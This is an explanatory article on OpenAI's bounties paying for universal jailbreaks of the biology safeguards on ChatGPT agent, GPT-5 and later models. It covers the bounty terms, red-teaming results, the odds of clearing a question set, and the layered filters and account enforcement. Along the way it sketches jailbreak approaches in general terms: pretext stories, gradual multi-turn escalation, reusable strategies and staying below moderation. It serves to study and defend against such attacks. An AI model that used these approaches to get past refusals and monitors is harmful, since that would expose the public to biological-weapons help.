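# OpenAI's bio bug bounties for universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

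## Jailbreaks, bug bounties and the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) called such a prompt a universal jailbreak. OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5 later that summer and turned the bounty into a standing programme in July 2026.

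ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just released, is a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. It can browse the web, run code, and read files the user has connected. GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. It consists of a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The biology safeguards relevant to the bounty apply to the thinking models.

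### One question or all of them

OpenAI trains its models to decline certain requests and runs automated filters that can block a message or an answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer has used training or filters to block. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, defines jailbreaks slightly more loosely, as prompts that "purposely try to circumvent model refusals". That definition would also include failed attempts, but only successful ones count for a bounty.

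A universal jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer all the questions it has been trained to refuse, while an ordinary jailbreak may work for only one. Suppose a film club runs a chatbot and trains it never to reveal how a film ends. One member gets the ending of a thriller by telling the chatbot that she is checking the subtitles for the last scene. Her story is an ordinary jailbreak, and it fails when she tries it on a silent comedy, which has no dialogue to check. Another member finds a paragraph that gets an answer when he pastes it above any question about any film. His paragraph is a universal jailbreak because it works even for films he has not yet thought of asking about.

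OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause severe harm with its models would have to keep probing them for weeks or months, because making a biological weapon takes many steps and a person can get stuck at each. A universal jailbreak would have to be found only once, whereas someone without one would need a new trick for every step, and each failed attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice the account and ban it. OpenAI therefore describes preventing universal jailbreaks as the core focus of its work on these safeguards.

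OpenAI tests its models against known jailbreaks with StrongReject, which inserts a jailbreak into a request the model should decline and then grades the response. Between 98.7% and 99.6% of ChatGPT agent's responses passed as safe, depending on the kind of request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports ranges of 99.5% to 99.9% for gpt-5-thinking and 93.4% to 97.8% for the fast model, gpt-5-main. These high scores are little help in judging whether a universal jailbreak could defeat the biology safeguards, because the test used only jailbreaks OpenAI already knew and covered four groups of requests that were not specific to biology (non-violent crime, violence, abuse and hate, and sexual content).

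Developers look for unknown jailbreaks through red teaming, in which people attack a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had sixteen experienced red teamers attack it, each with a doctorate relevant to biosafety. It also brought in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and gave it information no ordinary attacker would see, such as the text of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its filters. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven. By the time the bounty opened, it was therefore clear that universal jailbreaks of this product could exist, but not whether any had survived the patching or would turn up once many more people had access. A bounty continues the search after release and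 pays people according to what they find.

### How a software bug bounty works

A bug bounty, a practice from software security, is a standing or timed offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw under set rules. OpenAI has run one for its ordinary software since April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes. By March 2026, OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

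The rules first define which systems a tester may attack and how. Testers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. If a flaw exposes somebody else's data, the tester must stop, report it at once and delete any copies. In exchange, OpenAI offers "safe harbor", which protects people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

Then the tester has to prove that the flaw is real. Say she notices that changing one number in a web address opens a stranger's invoice. She writes down the address and the steps, and an engineer at the company follows them and sees the same invoice. Security people call this a proof of concept. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI values a reliable one because it isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates the impact. High-quality reports can now earn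 a multiple of the basic reward.

Payment depends on a flaw's severity, which for most findings is first rated on Bugcrowd's scale. OpenAI may raise or lower the rating, and it explains why to the researcher if it lowers it. An undated version of the rules lists rewards of $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and a maximum of $20,000. Under the rates from November 2026 that Pogorelec describes, a critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

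The last step is repair. OpenAI commits to fixing confirmed flaws promptly, and it credits the first person to report a unique flaw that leads to a change in code or configuration. The tester keeps the details confidential until OpenAI allows their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. In the invoice case, an engineer adds the missing check, enters the same address again and gets an error page, so everyone can see that the flaw is gone. This arrangement depends on being able to count flaws individually and tell when each is fixed.

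### Where the analogy fails

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its software bug bounty because, it says, model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. People who find a jailbreak can report it through a feedback form, but they receive no reward. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers abuse of its products but also excludes jailbreaks. The announcement referred to private campaigns that OpenAI runs from time to time on particular harms, such as biological risk. The bio bounties are therefore an exception to OpenAI's general practice.

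The first difficulty is reproducing a jailbreak. A language model normally builds its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. Some software bugs are intermittent too, but the invoice flaw gives the same result every time. OpenAI allows for variation between runs in another program, the Safety Bug Bounty, where an attack in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent qualifies if it works at least 50% of the time.

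The variation also makes it hard to know when a repair has worked. If a jailbreak succeeds half the time, an engineer who patches the system and then sees three refusals in three tries has learned little, because she would see the same result one time in eight without the patch. A patient attacker needs only one success, so a jailbreak that works one time in ten is still a threat, yet even twenty refusals in a row would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

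It is also hard to tell how much a repair has fixed. If the film club blocks the offending paragraph, its author can reword it and try again, and nobody knows whether the block stops other versions of the same idea until people have tried a good many of them. According to the system card, OpenAI has a procedure called rapid remediation for jailbreaks found after release. Staff may check that the jailbreak is reproducible, confirm that the automated systems missed it, patch those systems, update the policy and the safety tests, and work out whether the model itself needs retraining, which is a much bigger job than adding a missing check to a web page.

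A broader fix also hinders some honest users, unlike adding the check to the invoice page. A filter wide enough to catch every rewording of a dangerous request will usually also catch some innocent questions about biology, and OpenAI accepts that its filters sometimes block safe uses for this reason.

A jailbreak bounty is still useful, but it buys something different from a software bounty. A software bounty pays for each separate flaw, so the company gets a long list of repairs. The bio bounty reserves its top prize for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI describes the aim as testing whether a reproducible, universal jailbreak exists after release, so that it can learn from it and respond quickly. This makes the bounty closer to an experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, and the fixed set of questions is meant to make that outcome clear enough to decide whether to pay.

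### Why these models had the safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it can meaningfully help a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what such a person could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, along with security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership decides. The framework lists the results of public jailbreak bounties among the evidence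 that could support a claim of robustness. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology. In August, OpenAI did the same for gpt-5-thinking and extended the safeguards to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. In both cases it described the decision as a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A win in the bounty would therefore show that the safeguards had failed, but not how dangerous the model is without them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

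Anthropic, a rival developer, had already offered money for universal jailbreaks of its own safeguards when OpenAI began. OpenAI has announced four versions of its bounty:

- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent.
- 25 August 2025: GPT-5. Applications opened on this date, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) is dated 5 September.
- 23 April 2026: GPT-5.5, when applications opened for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).
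- 9 July 2026: the ongoing private programme, which OpenAI (2026) started with GPT-5.6.

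## The terms of the bounties, from application to award

OpenAI announced the ChatGPT agent bounty on 17 July 2025. It has published what applicants had to send in, what they had to sign and what they could win, but much less about how it chose participants and judged their work.

### Getting in

OpenAI invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", and anyone else could apply. It wanted experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so people without a background in biology could apply. The form asked for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI left the ten questions out of the announcement, so applicants had to write their plans without seeing them. OpenAI took applications for twelve days, until 29 July, and accepted people on a rolling basis.

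OpenAI has not disclosed how it chose among applicants, how many people it invited, how many applied or how many it admitted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ten people or several hundred attacked ChatGPT agent, and a failure to find a jailbreak would be much stronger evidence that its safeguards work in the second case.

The researcher and her friend each needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications, so the researcher could not publish even a prompt she had written herself, or show anyone the messages in which OpenAI accepted or rejected it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether or when the duty of confidentiality ends. In its software bounty, by contrast, OpenAI aims to clear a report for release within 90 days.

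### Testing

After the paperwork, OpenAI admitted participants to what it called the bio bug bounty platform, and testing began on 29 July. The company has not said who runs the platform or what participants see on it. Showing testers which safeguard stopped an attempt would help them a lot, because they could concentrate on that safeguard instead of guessing from a refusal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private organisations that tested a later model did get feedback on what was blocked at each stage. It is not publicly known whether bounty participants get the same help.

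The researcher would also want to know whether OpenAI might ban her account. OpenAI bans people who try to get dangerous biological help from ChatGPT agent, which is what a bounty participant does. Before the release, OpenAI tested its enforcement process on two days of its red teamers' conversations. The process queued every tester active on those days for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. OpenAI presumably makes some exception for the bounty, but the announcement contains nothing like the safe harbor promise in its software programme.

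OpenAI also did not announce a closing date for testing. The two main prizes were for the first to meet their terms, so the pair could have kept working for weeks after another team had won. OpenAI has not said whether it would have told them.

### Judging and payment

Suppose the researcher finds a prompt in the second week that gets answers to all ten questions, and submits it. According to the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI passes vulnerabilities found through the bounty to its rapid remediation team. OpenAI has not said whether the same team decides who gets the money, or whether anyone outside the company is involved in the decision.

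It matters who judges a submission because the decision requires discretion. In the red teaming before release, OpenAI's sixteen expert testers made 179 submissions, 16 of which scored above the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each of the 16, OpenAI either changed the product or decided, on manual review, that its policy allowed the content. A bounty participant could likewise submit an answer that looks dangerous on a scoring sheet but that OpenAI considers acceptable. OpenAI has published no procedure for appealing such a decision.

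If OpenAI accepted the prompt and no one had succeeded earlier, the researcher would receive $25,000. If she and her friend had needed several prompts to get all ten questions answered, they could still have earned $10,000 as the first team to do so with multiple prompts. OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller awards for partial wins, but it gave no scale for them, so a team with nine answers out of ten could not know in advance whether it would earn anything.

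### How the terms changed

OpenAI kept most of these terms for GPT-5 and changed many of them in 2026. The four versions compare as follows.

| Version | Product in scope | Questions | Subject | Prizes | Dates | Access | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT agent only | 10 | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear the set; $10,000 for the first team to clear it with several prompts; smaller discretionary awards | Applications 17 to 29 July 2025; testing from 29 July, no end date announced | Invitation or application | NDA on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
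| GPT-5 | GPT-5 only | 10 | Biology and chemistry | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Applications 25 August to 15 September 2025 (announcement dated 5 September); testing from 16 September, no end date announced | Invitation or application | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only | 5 | Biology | $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear the set; smaller discretionary awards | Applications 23 April to 22 June 2026; testing 28 April to 27 July | Invitation or application, in cohorts | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
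| Standing programme | GPT-5.6; also GPT-5.5 until 27 July 2026 | Not stated | Biology | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; smaller discretionary awards | Announced 9 July 2026; rolling applications, no end date announced | Application; GPT-5.5 applicants need not reapply | NDA, coverage not spelled out |

For GPT-5, OpenAI added the condition that the prompt had to work "without prompting moderation", meaning without setting off the automated checks around the model. It accepted applications for three weeks, closing them the day before testing began. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the entry on its application portal, confirms that applications opened in August, before the date on the announcement.

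The terms changed more for GPT-5.5. OpenAI cut the set from ten questions to five and described them as "bio" instead of "bio/chem". It gave no reason for either change and has not said whether the five are harder than the ten were. In September 2026 it was still treating new models as High capability in both biology and chemistry, so a jailbreak that worked only on chemistry questions would defeat safeguards that OpenAI thinks necessary but would not win the main prize.

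OpenAI also limited the GPT-5.5 bounty to Codex Desktop, the desktop app for its coding agent. A prompt that worked on the same model in ChatGPT, where far more people might try it, was out of scope unless it also worked in Codex Desktop. OpenAI did not explain this restriction either.

At the same time, OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize for clearing the set with several prompts. The first team to do this in 2025 was due that sum. In 2026, the same team would have been paid only if OpenAI counted its work as a partial win, and OpenAI would have decided the amount.

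OpenAI also changed the timetable, setting an end date for testing for the first time and accepting people in cohorts. Unsuccessful applications stayed open for later cohorts. heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives a 90-day testing period, from 28 April to 27 July, with applications open until 22 June. The only fixed prize was for the first winner, and someone who applied on the last day would have started at least 55 days after the first cohort, with at most 35 days left.

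In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent programme and doubled the main prize to $50,000. The new amount also applied to GPT-5.5, although testers had only 18 days left to work on it. The announcement is shorter than the earlier ones. It does not give the number of questions in the "predefined biosafety challenge", so it is unclear whether the five from April carried over. It also does not mention Codex Desktop in connection with GPT-5.6. Applicants now submit their name, affiliation and an account of their experience, and the announcement no longer mentions a plan.

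OpenAI also changed who can win the main prize. The three earlier versions promised it to the first universal jailbreak, but the July version offered $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak". This may mean that every new one earns the full amount, which would make sense in a programme with no end date, or OpenAI may just have shortened the sentence. A researcher deciding whether to spend a month on the problem would need to ask OpenAI which it meant.

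OpenAI said only that it wants the new programme to strengthen its safeguards for advanced biological capabilities, the same general reason it had given each time. It did not explain why it doubled the prize. NDTV linked the increase to the growing importance of AI safety as models become more capable, but this was NDTV's own interpretation.

### Public and private bounties

OpenAI has called these programmes both public and private. In July 2025 it described the ChatGPT agent bounty as "a public bug bounty program" and, in the same sentence, limited it to selected researchers. By March 2026 it was calling the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties "private bug bounty campaigns", and in July 2026 it called the standing programme private as well.

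The application process had hardly changed between those dates. The 2025 bounties were public in that OpenAI advertised them and let anyone apply. In software security, however, a public bounty usually accepts reports from anyone, while a private one is open only to chosen testers. By that usage, all four versions have been private. The label matters somewhat because the Preparedness Framework counts public jailbreak bounties as possible evidence of robustness, and outsiders can learn much less from a bounty with hand-picked participants and confidential findings.

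OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty has been open to the public since 25 March 2026. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, models that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information (including information about their hidden reasoning), and ways of evading account restrictions such as suspensions and bans. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, put the maximum payment at $7,500.

That programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams pass each other reports sent to the wrong programme, but OpenAI has described no similar route into the bio bounty. So if OpenAI rejected the researcher's application and she found a universal jailbreak anyway, she could report it, but no OpenAI programme would promise to pay her.

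The Security Bug Bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws, pays the most. Its maximum was already $100,000 in March 2026, according to Quinn. In November 2026, OpenAI kept that maximum for base rewards but raised the payments below it. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives larger bonuses to researchers at higher tiers. Anyone awarded a bounty in the previous 30 days would receive the difference between the old and new rates.

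When OpenAI doubled the bio prize to $50,000, it did not announce that the increase would apply retroactively. The new prize is half the highest base reward for a software flaw and more than six times the maximum that Quinn reports for the Safety Bug Bounty.

### Whether the bounty has moved to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026, and added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. At the end of October, OpenAI's bounty page was unchanged, with GPT-5.6 in scope and a prize of $50,000. The November increase that Pogorelec describes was for software vulnerabilities, and her report does not mention the bio bounty.

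The unchanged page is weak evidence of which model participants are attacking. OpenAI wrote in July that it would communicate future changes in scope "to our researchers", who have signed NDAs, so it could have moved the bounty to GPT-6 Astra without public notice.

OpenAI's system card for Astra does not mention the bio bounty in its account of jailbreak testing, which describes automated attacks, tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and work by the four private red-teaming organisations. The omission is not conclusive, because that account is mainly about testing before release and the bounty has always tested models already in use.

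The answer matters because the models differ greatly. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against several of them with the outer filters switched off. The Sol version of GPT-5.6 refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models. Even so, a prompt that defeats GPT-5.6 might well fail on Astra, and a bounty confined to GPT-5.6 would give OpenAI little evidence about its strongest model.

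Such a bounty would be more informative about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI gave both models the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so a technique for getting past GPT-5.6's filters could still be useful against them. An attacker would also have to get past the models' own refusals, which are much stronger than before. GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% of the same biology prompts.

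## How a winning jailbreak is defined

For GPT-5, OpenAI asked for "one universal jailbreaking prompt" that would get all ten questions answered "from a clean chat without prompting moderation". Of these four conditions, all but the last, avoiding moderation, come from the ChatGPT agent bounty. Each condition excludes some attacks that would be useful to a real attacker.

### The four conditions

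A participant has to use one prompt for all ten questions. A researcher who gets six answers with one prompt and the remaining four with another misses the main prize, even though two prompts would be almost as useful as one to someone planning an attack.

The prompt must also work on every question. This rules out jailbreaks that depend on the topic, such as the subtitle story that failed on a silent comedy, and prompts that fail one time in ten for no identifiable reason.

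A clean chat is a new conversation with no earlier messages. Requiring a single prompt in a clean chat rules out approaches that build up over several messages. A member of the film club might chat for an hour about how thrillers work, get the chatbot to agree that endings are the best part, and only then ask for one. Her final message would not work on its own in a new conversation. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI considered a similar risk, that users would ask for slightly more detail each time. It judged the risk low because novices had gained no significant help from the product in a test. The bounty does little to check that judgement, because a skilled participant who found a gradual approach could not win with it.

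OpenAI's public wording leaves unclear whether each question needs its own clean chat. If a participant may ask all ten in one conversation, only the first is asked in a clean chat, and its answer could help with the second.

The ban on triggering moderation matters when an answer reaches the participant but OpenAI's filters still react. If the filters block the whole answer, the participant has nothing to submit, with or without the ban. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden biological information might appear briefly in the visible record of the agent's work, even if the filters then blocked the final answer. Under the July 2025 rule, a participant could have argued that what appeared there answered the question. Under the GPT-5 rule, that claim would fail because the filters had blocked the final answer.

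*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in Anthropic's own bounty. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had set up the filter. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the filter had flagged the content. Anthropic did not count the report as a universal jailbreak, although the participant had received text that the filter was supposed to stop.

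The moderation condition means the bounty also tests whether OpenAI can detect a jailbreak. A prompt might produce ten complete answers while an automated check silently flags the conversation for review. That jailbreak would be much less useful to an attacker who needs the account for weeks or months, so it makes sense for OpenAI to reserve the prize for jailbreaks that go unnoticed. But OpenAI has not said whether silent flags count, and a participant may not be able to see them as she can see a block. If they do count, she could submit ten good answers and learn only afterwards that she had failed.

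Testing answers and detection together makes failed attempts harder to interpret. If nobody wins, the model's own refusals may be strong, or they may be weak and the filters may be blocking every attack. When the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI switched off some protections and enforcement so that the institute could test parts of the system separately. FAR.AI, a research organisation, also tested ChatGPT agent, and in 40 hours it found three weaknesses that got past some layers of defence but not all. OpenAI can learn from such findings which layers it relies on most, but none of them would win the bounty.

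### A fixed text or a method

OpenAI has described a winning jailbreak in two ways. On the web page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked for a "prompt". In the system card, published the same day, it wrote that researchers would try to solve a "ladder" of several steps with "a single jailbreak strategy". In 2026, OpenAI again asked for one prompt on the application page for GPT-5.5 but wrote of a single strategy in that model's system card.

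A strategy is a way of producing prompts. When the film club member's subtitle story fails on the silent comedy, she could tell the chatbot that she is checking the piano score instead. For a nature film, she could say she is checking the animal sounds. Her wording changes, but she always pretends to be checking some technical detail of the last scene, and she might get through the club's whole catalogue this way. She has a universal jailbreak if OpenAI pays for strategies, but many ordinary jailbreaks if it pays only for a fixed prompt.

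Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more broadly, as a "prompting approach" that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries" in a field and produces detailed harmful information. The approach may be automated, so a program that rewrites the attack for each question would qualify. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), restates the definition with "a majority" in place of "the vast majority".

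A fixed text is easier to judge than a method because a grader can paste it above each question and read the answers. With a method, the grader also has to decide how far the wording may change before it becomes a different method. "Give the model a believable excuse" could cover a large share of all jailbreaks, and a prize for anything that broad would be meaningless.

If a fixed jailbreak text leaks, people with no skill can copy it and use it within minutes. Adapting a method takes some understanding, unless somebody has automated it. But a method is harder to block, because OpenAI has to work out what all its versions have in common, including versions nobody has written yet. A bounty that accepted only fixed texts could therefore miss the jailbreaks that would take longest to block.

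The 2025 terms suggest the strict reading. OpenAI offered its second prize for answering all ten questions with "multiple jailbreak prompts", which fairly describes what the film club member does. OpenAI no longer offers that prize, so she now has more to lose from a strict reading. For the standing programme, OpenAI wrote only of "universal jailbreaks" and did not mention a one-prompt limit, a clean chat or moderation. OpenAI may give participants fuller rules after they sign the NDA, but the published terms do not settle whether a method can win.

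### Ten questions or five

A winning jailbreak must work on every question, which makes the bounty much harder to win than the success rate on a single question would suggest. If a prompt works on each question independently with probability p, its chance of working on all n questions is p^n.

| Chance of success per try | Tries per question | Chance of clearing ten | Chance of clearing five |
|---|---|---|---|
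| 90% | 1 | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 50% | 3 | 26% | 51% |

A jailbreak prompt that works nine times in ten on each question would still fail to clear all ten questions about two times in three. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed 93% of the time on each question, or 87% if there were five questions.

Retries affect the odds of winning even more than the number of questions does. With three tries per question, a prompt that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing each question, because it fails only if all three tries fail. Its chance of passing all ten questions rises from one in a thousand to about one in four.

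In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI applies the same reasoning to laboratory work. Errors compound across the steps of an experiment, so one step with a low success rate can limit the whole project's chance of success. The all-questions rule shares this feature with the task OpenAI is worried about.

A shorter set also makes a lucky win more likely. A prompt that works on only 60% of dangerous questions is far from universal, but it would succeed on all of five independent questions about 8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten. If a participant ran the set twenty times, she would have an 80% chance of succeeding on all five questions at least once, compared with 11% for ten. Unless OpenAI repeats the test before paying, a win on five questions is weaker evidence that a jailbreak is universal than a win on ten.

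All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but real questions probably are not. A prompt that overrides the model's safety training on one biology question may well do so on the next. In the extreme case, half of a team's prompts defeat the safeguards completely and the other half do nothing. The average success rate per question is still 50%, as in the last two rows of the table, but half of the prompts clear the whole set on the first try however many questions it contains, so cutting the set from ten to five would make no difference.

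Overlap between questions has a similar effect. If ten questions formed five pairs, and any prompt that got one of a pair also got the other, the set would be no harder than five independent questions. A prompt with a 90% chance of success on each question would then clear all ten 59% of the time.

Harder questions can also offset the advantage of having fewer of them. If the five remaining questions lower a prompt's success rate on each question from 90% to 80%, its chance of succeeding on all five is 33%, almost the same as the 35% it had with ten easier ones. A single hard question can also keep the overall chance low. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time on each of nine questions and 20% of the time on the tenth has a 13% chance of succeeding on all ten. Removing five of the easy questions raises that chance only to 16%.

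The last case may be close to the real one. OpenAI called the 2025 set both a "ten-level" challenge and a ladder, which suggests that the questions got harder, though it never said so. If so, it could have removed the five easiest questions without making the prize much easier to win. Outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-5.5 bounty was easier than the two before it without knowing how hard the questions are or how much they overlap.

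### What OpenAI left out of the public rule

The rule requires a prompt to "successfully answer" the questions, but OpenAI has not published what makes an answer successful. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but also make it less capable, so its answers may be of little use. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, and 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. A participant using the second jailbreak might get a confident reply to every question in OpenAI's set, many of them wrong.

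OpenAI could not insist on perfect accuracy, because no jailbreak can extract a correct answer to a question that the model gets wrong even without safeguards. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had seven biosafety experts try a version with its refusals removed. They found it highly capable on questions of knowledge, but it still got some details wrong that could set a moderately experienced person back by months. A fair standard would have to compare the jailbroken answer with what the model could say without safeguards, which is roughly what Anthropic does.

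OpenAI also has not said how many tries a participant gets or whether it reruns a winning prompt. Its stated aim of finding a "reproducible" jailbreak implies that one lucky run is not enough, but the same jailbreak could win or lose depending on how OpenAI tests reproducibility. If OpenAI applied the 50% threshold from its Safety Bug Bounty to each question separately, a prompt that worked half the time on each question would pass, even though it would clear all ten in a single run only once in 1,024 attempts. If OpenAI instead required two complete runs in a row, even a prompt with a 90% success rate on each question would succeed only 12% of the time.

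OpenAI has not said who judges a submission or how the judge marks the answers. It uses language models to grade its routine tests for forbidden content, but it scored its red teamers' biology submissions against detailed checklists with help from an expert. A language model can mark thousands of answers cheaply and consistently, while an expert is more likely to notice that an impressive-looking protocol would not work. OpenAI may well use both, but participants cannot tell from the public terms.

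### When a jailbreak opens only some of the questions

Anthropic used almost the same all-questions rule before OpenAI did. It gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail. Anthropic reported that nobody had succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post named after Anthropic's paper, that he was disappointed by the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps" in the protection.

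Anthropic's results gave him some support. Sharma and colleagues report that participants did extract some harmful information. When the graders required about as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions. The statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak would also be true if nobody had got any answers at all.

The main reply to Willison is that a dangerous novice needs help at many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains significantly only if the model answers the vast majority of his questions reliably and in detail. Defenders of the rule can also point out that OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial results.

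The number of questions a prompt answers doesn't show how much it would help an attacker. If a prompt gets full answers to seven of the ten questions, its usefulness depends on which three are missing. In its analysis of how an attack might proceed, OpenAI identifies critical steps, which an attacker has to complete and where AI's help would be central. Someone who fails at one would be slowed down significantly or give up. If the three unanswered questions concern such steps and the attacker has no other source, the seven answers may do him little good. If they concern matters he could look up in a textbook, he has nearly everything he needs.

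The attacker can also keep a prompt that works on seven questions and look for other prompts for the rest. If his plan had thirty steps and the prompt worked on 70% of them, he would need new tricks for only nine. Those nine would still expose him to detection, so he is worse off than someone with a universal jailbreak, but he has avoided most of the work the safeguards were supposed to impose. The threat model therefore justifies treating a universal jailbreak as the worst outcome, but not counting seven out of ten as a success for the defence.

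Partial awards address a different part of the objection. If the researcher submits her seven answers, OpenAI can pay her and fix the weakness, and its procedure for fixing jailbreaks also covers vulnerabilities that aren't universal. But the award is discretionary, so she may prefer to keep working towards ten instead of showing OpenAI a prompt that it might then block. Even if she submits it, the public may not hear about it, because OpenAI has not committed to reporting partial wins.

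Anthropic later took a middle course. Cunningham and colleagues counted any attack that answered more than five of eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". That means at least six, or 75%, which on a ten-question test would require eight. They also scaled payments to the number of questions answered. In later rounds they raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones, so they too thought universality deserved extra money.

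Their figures show how much an all-or-nothing count can miss. Against an older set of filters, participants found thirteen high-risk vulnerabilities, but only four drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Against a newer system they found five, but none drew answers to every question in detail comparable to an unprotected model. A rule that recorded only complete wins would have reported none of these five, even though they showed that the system was open to serious attacks. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for the newer system, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

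## What OpenAI means by robust safeguards

A winning prompt has to get past the model's own safety training and two automated filters around it. As a fourth layer, OpenAI reviews accounts and bans people who seek dangerous biological help. OpenAI expects each layer to fail sometimes, but it calls the safeguards robust because it thinks an attacker would need the layers to keep failing for weeks.

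### The four layers

All four layers rely on the same classification of biological content. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts on a model of how an attack might proceed, and used it to sort content into three main groups. "Biological weaponization" is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" is practical help with designing, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even when the aim may be a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" is general explanation that would not let anyone start laboratory work. A pupil who asks how vaccines train the immune system needs only low-risk content and should get a full answer. A vaccine developer who asks for detailed help growing a virus wants high-risk content, so ChatGPT agent should keep its answer general, however honest she is. (OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted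 customers like her a less restricted version.)

The first safeguard is safety training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a method called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows instead of choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal.

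The topical classifier comes next. This fast model separates biology from everything else and passes anything it marks as biology to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines which group the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. Most conversations aren't about biology, so the slower model should only need to process a small share of them. In ChatGPT agent, both filters run on all traffic, checking the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

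Account enforcement is the only layer that deals with a person's behaviour over time, so it can still work after a dangerous answer has got through. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat, and staff review the suspicious ones with the help of biothreat experts. OpenAI bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police.

### How the layers scored

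OpenAI scored the two filters on recall, the share of relevant content a filter catches, and precision, the share of what it catches that is relevant. For the safety training, OpenAI measured how often the model responded safely without the filters, either by refusing or by keeping its answer too general to act on.

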